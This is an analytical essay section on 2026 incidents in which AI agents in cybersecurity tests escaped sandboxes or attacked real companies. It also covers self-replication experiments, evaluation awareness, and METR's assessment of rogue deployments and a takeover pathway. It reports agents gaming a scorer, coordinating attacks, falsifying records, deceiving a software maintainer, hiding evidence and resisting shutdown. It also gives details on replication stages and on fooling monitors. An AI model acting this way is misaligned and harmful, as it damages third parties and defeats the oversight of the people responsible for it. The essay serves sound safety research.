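The rebuilt service comes close to a controlled test. OpenAI found a hole, closed it and put the same kind of agents back to work, and they soon found another. The agents could therefore do more than exploit one careless setting.

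But the agents may have had an unusual advantage, because their model may have already practiced against this same service. OpenAI says that the research model behind the new message board was in training during the weeks when agents had the old board and unintended access to the internet. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common over part of that training. The model's success may therefore overstate how well it would have done against an unfamiliar barrier.

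The number of agents also matters. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of the total. A skill that most agents never showed was enough for the attack, because one agent could post a discovery and hundreds of others could use it. Repeated runs are therefore more dangerous than a calculation that treats them as independent suggests, and the size of the attack is weak evidence of a typical agent's skill.

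The agents also shared research work. METR found that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the task but gave the others useful information. Security challenges usually test one agent at a time, so they could miss this ability to work together.

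### The limits of the outside investigation

Most of the independent evidence comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them in advance to seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the events in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's research machines, the extent of the security breach, or the effectiveness of the safeguards. So the account of which barriers held and which failed comes mainly from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

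The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the attacking, and they depended on OpenAI for the records. To check that the records were complete, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in the records were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right. The contents of the records were less reliable, because agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. Every alteration the investigators found was an obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

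The three investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long. This was far more than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. METR warns that the analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, or interpreted the attackers' reasons too charitably. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but was not confident that it would have.

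OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. One noted omission concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

In a footnote, METR adds that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The report is still the best outside evidence on what the agents did, but METR did not set out to judge OpenAI's security.

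### Four companies and one testing firm

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, all in Irregular's tests, where neither company had noticed the open connection.

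The most serious damage occurred because Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and attacked it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

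Anthropic says that Claude used weak passwords and services that required no login, and that it neither found nor used any complex flaw. The Mythos 5 case stands out for the model's persistence. The model met repeated obstacles in setting up the account it needed to publish the program, and it kept trying alternatives until one worked. Anthropic remarks that a human participant would probably have realised along the way that this was no longer an exercise.

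In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had too readily dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet, and that its July statement had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. The first search had missed this incident because some of the records were left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

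In the later assessment, Anthropic keeps one part of the original explanation, its belief that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is plausible, but the incidents can't confirm it, because Claude had no barrier to defeat.

Meta reported a similar case on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". Meta did not name the model, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report that identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1. The model exploited a security flaw at another company and, according to ChannelWise, changed some of that company's internal systems. Irregular described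 the event as a basic configuration error, not a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack.

Google's case became public last. As Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The invented company in the exercise again shared its name with a real one. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials left in a public code repository. Google says the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

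Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July. It had decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Willison notes that Google confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

Irregular has since said that the breaches at Google, Anthropic and Meta, and some further ones at OpenAI, were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the breaches therefore point to a problem with managing a supplier, since they came from one badly configured test environment. They would have been evidence about what models can do if four companies had lost control of their models separately.

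The four companies' models got online for the same reason, so their cases amount to roughly one observation about containment. But they are separate observations about what models do once online, since models from all four developers broke into real systems. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic dates its own from January and April onwards, so the problem seems to have gone unnoticed for months. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests.

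### The tests at the AI Security Institute

AISI's July incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet because it wanted to measure what models could do with a human attacker's resources, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

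In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

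AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The case is therefore not evidence of how well the sandbox would have resisted an attack. But it shows that an agent struggling with a technical task may try to manipulate people instead, which SandboxEscapeBench does not test.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

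### The cases compared

| Case | Connection to the internet | How agents entered, or tried to enter, other systems | When the developer or tester recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents defeated the barrier | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | July 19 to 20, more than a week after the attack began |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Open by mistake | Mostly weak passwords and unprotected services; one malicious program | July and August, for incidents dating back to January |
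| Meta | Open by mistake | A security flaw | Late July |
| Google, three break-ins | Open by mistake | Guessed passwords and exposed credentials | Late July, for break-ins in May |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Malicious code and deception; the serious attempts failed | July 28, three days after the first action |

The OpenAI case is the only direct test of the second premise, because it is the only one in which the agents had to defeat a barrier to get online. The other cases are evidence about what models will attempt, which is the third premise, and about how often people make mistakes when building test environments.

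The last column shows that AISI noticed the problem within days, but the AI companies mostly took weeks or months. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two victim organisations it had reached by July 30 had detected the intrusion. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said after AISI's report that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

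### Human error or more capable models

On one reading, the incidents mainly show that people built and supervised the tests badly. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details of the Google case "point to human error". Much of the other evidence supports this reading. One supplier's mistake led to the cases at four companies, and OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Existing safeguards might also have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic found that the security filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed.

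The other reading is that models can now turn small errors into serious breaches. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. Understanding AI similarly concludes that the best models can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but notes that the public versions would almost certainly refuse.

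Each company has some interest in the explanation it prefers. Blaming a supplier's configuration draws attention away from how a company's models behaved once they were online. Emphasising how capable the models were can make weak security seem more excusable, and it advertises the product. But OpenAI's reports describe its failures in detail, and Anthropic revised its first account in a way that made its models look worse. Those admissions are more credible than the parts of each account that favour the company.

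The two readings are compatible, because an open connection is harmless unless the agent can use it. The best evidence that models differ in what they do with such a connection comes from AISI, which gave seven models the same access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The runs were not independent, because some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The difference may also reflect inclination more than skill. GPT-5.6 Sol is a capable hacker, as its part in the Hugging Face attack shows, yet it rarely went beyond the task in AISI's tests. To separate inclination from skill, researchers would need to know how older and weaker models behaved when they had the same kind of connection by accident. Anthropic's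 wide search found no similarly severe incident before January 2026, but it's unclear how many earlier models had the opportunity.

Attributing the failures to human error is reassuring only if people can stop making such errors, and there is reason to doubt that they can. AISI specialises in this work, yet it left unintended gaps in both SandboxEscapeBench and Zero Energy. OpenAI thought it had repaired its package service in July. Developers can make fewer mistakes and add layers of protection so that one mistake is not enough to let a model escape, but it would be unwise to rely on a sandbox that is safe only if nobody has made a mistake.

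The incidents do not show that models can escape a well-sealed sandbox, because OpenAI's agents had a connected service to attack, a shared place to exchange discoveries and weeks in which nobody stopped them. In August, OpenAI announced stricter isolation for risky work, with two separate layers of network controls, though some of its research systems still needed upgrades. But in September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. That event alone does not show whether the new controls failed or the model was running somewhere they did not yet cover. These two explanations would have very different implications for the second premise.

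## Whether a model would try

The argument's third premise is that some model with the skill to breach a real barrier would do so without being asked. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 while trying to pass a test. There is little evidence so far that any model seeks independence for its own sake, but searches for it have been limited, and models often suspect they are being tested.

### Three routes to an attempt

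A model might try to break out because someone tells it to, because getting out would help it finish another task, or because it seeks independence as an end in itself. "Seeks" here describes what the model's actions work towards, regardless of what it feels, if anything.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had told an early version of Mythos to try to break out of a sandbox with no internet connection. The model succeeded and found a way to email a researcher about it, according to Fortune. This showed that the model could escape and would follow an instruction to do so, but not whether it would have tried without being told.

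A month later, OpenAI described a small example of the second route. One of its internal models was told to post benchmark results to an internal Slack channel, but it got around its sandbox's restrictions and posted them on GitHub instead. Nobody had asked it to leave the sandbox, but doing so let it publish the results.

There is no confirmed example of the third route. The clearest sign of it would be a model that tried to escape when its task gave it no reason to, or that kept working to stay out after the task was over.

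Scores on security challenges are evidence about the first route only. In SandboxEscapeBench, the model is told to escape, so a model that would never do so unasked can get the same score as one that would escape at the first opportunity. Refusals are also weak evidence about the other routes. Test records can reveal more than scores because they show whether the model broke rules without being asked to.

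### What OpenAI's agents were after

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to use only the flaw specified in their task, so OpenAI had not told them to attack it. To find out why they did, METR had analysis agents study the reasoning of 100 of the attackers, all of which joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
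|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier records were the main reason for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail, but the gap is large enough that the scorer would still be the more common reason even with a moderate number of errors.

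Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Many had tasks where using that flaw was impossible, so they looked for a way to make the scorer accept the flag anyway.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag. They could have passed by submitting it. OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". A developer therefore can't rule out a breakout just because the model would gain nothing from it, since the model may act on a false belief that it would.

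Many of the agents identified their actions as out of bounds. METR examined between 10 and 30 records on this point and found that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended. It found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack, over 90% joined the attack.

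A few agents declined to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes calling the attack "clearly unethical". Others set limits but carried on. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, then dropped the idea after a different agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

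No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. Their ethical reasoning sometimes changed how they attacked but rarely stopped them.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack. The first is reward hacking, which its training had sometimes reinforced. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including cheating. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in the test system, copied the original and received a high reward. In a training run that contributed to the main attacking model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and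 probed the systems around them. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour.

The second pattern is persistence on tasks that seem impossible. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. (The benchmark's creators think more than 198 tasks are impossible, but OpenAI's scorer also accepted flags obtained through other flaws.) Agents that spent unusually high effort on reasoning drove most of the attack, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. Developers can't simply train persistence away, because it also helps a model finish difficult work. In a heading, OpenAI's technical report calls persistence "valuable" but warns that it can amplify misalignment.

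The third pattern is unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and talk to one another, and it believes that they generalised this to settings where they were supposed to work alone. The communication typically began when one agent left a note for its own later use and other agents found it.

The fourth is that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The first two routes overlap in such cases, because the agent is following an instruction, but from another agent that has no authority to give it.

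This account is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's evidence is mostly that the behaviour became more common during training and then appeared in the attack. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the suspect tasks and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents was less conclusive. Anthropic found that its models had pursued tasks recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing. It searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as they went on. OpenAI's explanation may therefore not apply to other companies' models.

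### The search for a wish for independence

Some of the July evidence points towards the third route. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Both findings fit the view in Astral Codex Ten that training for success also teaches models to gain capabilities in general. METR had already judged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that agents at the leading companies plausibly had the motive and means to start a small rogue deployment. But METR counts agents as having a motive if they might attempt harmful actions, including for the sake of a task.

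Other details are evidence against a motive to escape human control. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others cheat. An agent that valued its own survival would have had good reason to refuse, although the agents' willingness doesn't rule out an aim shared by many copies of a model. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

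A model with a lasting hidden aim would also have reason to hide from the people who could stop it, so METR's search for concealment is relevant. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but METR found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their work, but in the cases METR saw, the aim was to mislead the automated scorer. OpenAI's researchers, who were also searching for severe deception, told METR they had found nothing notable so far.

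Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems. Each involved a single agent that kept to its exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This was a step in the exercise, though out of context it might look like preparation for independence. Anthropic's September report on Claude Mythos 5.1 also described misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, all of it aimed at completing the user's task.

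Models sometimes deceive people to complete a task. In AISI's July test, after a member of the public identified Mythos 5's malicious code, the model removed evidence and claimed that it had included the code by accident, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Concealment alone therefore does not prove a wish for independence.

These searches would probably have found an agent that openly planned to escape. They are much weaker evidence that no agent kept such a plan out of its written reasoning, since models don't always write down everything that affects their choices. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

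### Skill and inclination can come apart

Skill alone does not determine whether models leave their sandboxes. In Anthropic's tests, newer models did so less often, even though they were more skilled. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

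Two evaluations suggest that skill rose in Mythos 5.2 while the rate of leaving the sandbox fell to about a thirteenth of what it had been. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model was better at finding software flaws. METR (2026) tested it before release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR's judgement rests mainly on a task in AI research, so Kovacs's report is more direct evidence about hacking.

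Changing the setting can affect a single model's behavior even more. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. The model had the same knowledge in both settings, though the supporting software may also have limited what it could do.

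Models also differ in what stops them. Anthropic re-ran its incidents from various points with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of a misconfigured security challenge, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in July.

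Developers therefore seem able to reduce the inclination without reducing the skill. Anthropic thinks new training environments caused the decline in biased reasoning, and found that adding more of them reduced such reasoning further. But 3.1% is still a high rate for a heavily used model. Over 100 independent situations as tempting as those in the test, the chance of at least one such action would be about 96%. Most real work presumably offers less temptation than a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose.

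### Models that suspect a test

A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Anthropic tries to measure how often its models recognise tests. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each record, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

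cheema's objection is that Anthropic does not report how much this changes what the model does, or in which direction. An example with invented figures shows why that matters. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it had suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 5.4% in the rest, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. But if it had suspected a test in 95% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 62%. The 43% figure comes from different tests, so it can't determine which case is closer to the truth.

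Suspecting that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model may be more careful if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but less careful if it thinks its target is imaginary. Simulated tests could therefore understate or overstate how often models would act harmfully in real environments.

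Two investigations of AISI's July incident appeared on the same day in October 2026: Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and one by researchers at AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. In the Mythos comparison, the fall from 39% to 3.1% means much less if the newer model is mainly better at recognising tests.

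A model's claim to be in a simulation does not reliably excuse its behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real.

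Harmful behaviour in a test is more informative about the third premise than good behaviour, because a model may hold back only because it suspects a test. A model that attacks may not believe the excuse it gives. Incidents on real systems avoid part of this problem because their consequences were real, but they are too few and unusual to show how often harmful behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Whether the motive matters

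Some people argue that the July attack is not an early case of an AI trying to escape, because a model chasing a score is not seeking freedom. The evidence about the agents' aims mostly supports this view. According to the security company ZeroPath, Hugging Face concluded that the agent had broken in because it was trying to cheat on its test.

The reply is that the damage does not depend on the motive. Hugging Face had to remove intruders from its servers whatever they were looking for. UK AISI warned after its own incident that harm can arise when capable agents exceed their permissions, as well as when people misuse them. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The third premise requires only that a model would break out, so breaking out to cheat on a test satisfies it.

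The motive matters more for what happens after an escape and for how to prevent one. An agent that escapes only to get a better score has little reason to stay free afterwards, and its developer can reduce the incentive to escape by removing impossible tasks and rewarding models that stop and report that a task is broken, as OpenAI has begun to do. Neither measure would remove the incentive for a model that sought independence for its own sake.

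But an ordinary task can also give a model reason to resist control if the task has no natural end or if being switched off would prevent the model from finishing it. In Palisade Research's experiments, some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and the goal of completing their task is enough to explain that. A model with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, could have a lasting reason to stay out of its developer's control even if it didn't value freedom.

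## What a model would need after a breakout

The argument's fourth premise is that an escaped model could stay out of human control. Models can now break into a weakly defended server and start a working copy of an AI model there without human help. But nobody has publicly shown a model finding its own hardware, paying for it and surviving a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI's agents did none of this in July 2026. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, and the attack tapered off as their runs ended. Some researchers worry more about agents that stay on the developer's computers, which already provide most of what a model needs.

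### From a breakout to a full escape

A model that has broken out still needs a set of weights that its developer does not control. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). An agent using one employee's permissions would therefore have to persuade a second person or bypass the approval requirement. It could instead install a model whose weights are public, but then the escaped model would be a different and probably weaker one.

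The copy also needs GPUs, the chips that run large models. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, a mid-sized Qwen model ran on two high-end GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, or roughly $120 to $190 a day. Smaller models ran on one GPU for $1 to $2 an hour. The most capable commercial models may need much more hardware and specialised equipment. A model would have to earn or steal the money for rent, or break into some of the small share of internet servers that already have suitable GPUs.

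The copies then have to survive attempts to stop them, which is easier if there are many of them on machines with different owners. Making many copies takes time, and somebody may notice. Each copy in the experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. A model may be detected sooner than that, because GPUs are expensive and their owners have reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

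In November 2024, Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR described the "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues write treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Self-spreading programs, known as worms, have existed for decades, but an AI agent could also look for new flaws in each system it reached and adapt when defenders responded.

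Such a population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. If 33% of attempts on suitable servers succeed, each copy has to reach more than three such servers. If 6% succeed, it has to reach about 17. Both rates come from experiments by Air and colleagues, where the targets were easy, so copies in a real population would probably have to reach more servers. Defenders can therefore stop the growth by making suitable servers harder to enter or by removing copies sooner, without having to find every copy at once.

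### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication into four groups of skills and tests them separately.

| Group | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but failed every identity check |
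| Replicating onto new computers | Install working copies that can install further copies | Models struggled |
| Persistence | Set up a system for directing a network of machines | Models struggled to build lasting set-ups from scratch |

The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. AISI tested seven models, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten.

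Success rates on 11 of the 20 families rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by the summer of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several stages in sequence without being noticed. It had seen no model try to replicate without being asked.

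AISI gave the models considerable help by simulating many of the outside services, simplifying the tasks and setting each one separately, so that failing at one stage did not prevent a model from attempting the next. AISI therefore firmly concludes from the scores only that a model unable to do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself. A model that passed them all might still fail to put the stages together.

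### Copying a model from start to finish

Later experiments combined some of the stages. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and others in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target computer. Air and colleagues made models break into the target before copying themselves, and recorded milestones that show where three generations of Claude failed.

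| Model | Gained full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Got a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

All three models broke in easily, so nearly all the improvement came in the later stages, which AISI had found hardest. Opus 4 mostly failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but could not get the copy to answer requests. Opus 4.6, released three months later, mostly solved that problem too.

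Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to a small Qwen model running on a rented computer in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies then did the same in Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still working.

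However, the researchers had supplied much of what an escaping model would have to find. They told the model which server to attack, and they gave every server a suitable GPU, a flaw that was easy to exploit and login details the model could steal. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model, so they did not have to obtain their own weights. The models also did not have to earn money to pay for servers, and nobody tried to remove the copies. The experiment is strong evidence that models can install themselves on a server they have broken into, but almost no evidence about the other requirements. Air and colleagues think, but did not test, that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that a model can reach and break into.

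As these abilities improved, developers gave them less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but reduced it to a checkpoint in the 2024 version of its policy and removed it from the policy's safeguard thresholds in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

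### METR's assessment of four companies

An agent inside an AI company could do without much of this. The company has already bought the hardware, and the agent may be able to start more copies of a model without handling its weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether agents could run a rogue deployment in this way at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

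Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. METR assessed companies instead of individual models, which let it consider what agents had permission to do as well as what they could do.

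METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When METR's tester gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them effective, the models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. A model would also need money. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much as it could, made nothing in four runs.

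On motive, METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, but it knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Agents often had the same permissions as the employee they worked for. METR's tester, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes. A model has nowhere private to keep notes, and the most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile model within a few days, or weeks at most.

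METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. Rein thought an agent at Anthropic could obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model.

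This is the best public evidence against the fourth premise, but the companies had some influence over it. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove their own non-public information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusion. These arrangements would tend to make the companies look safer than they were. The finding also depends on models being poor strategists, a kind of weakness that developers are working hard to fix. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

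### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, who led the *Frontier Risk Report* with Hjalmar Wijk, also investigated the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, speaking personally and not for METR, Cotra argued that the attack felt more than half way to a full AI takeover when compared with the cheating known six months earlier. The argument runs through the AI company itself:

1. The earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on long projects to deceive a scorer.
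2. Another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months.
3. The hidden agents could recruit newer and more capable models, influence their training and weaken the company's monitoring.
4. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden agents could gain control of the company and of how it developed later models.
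5. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models entirely, which would make it possible for the agents to seize physical power.

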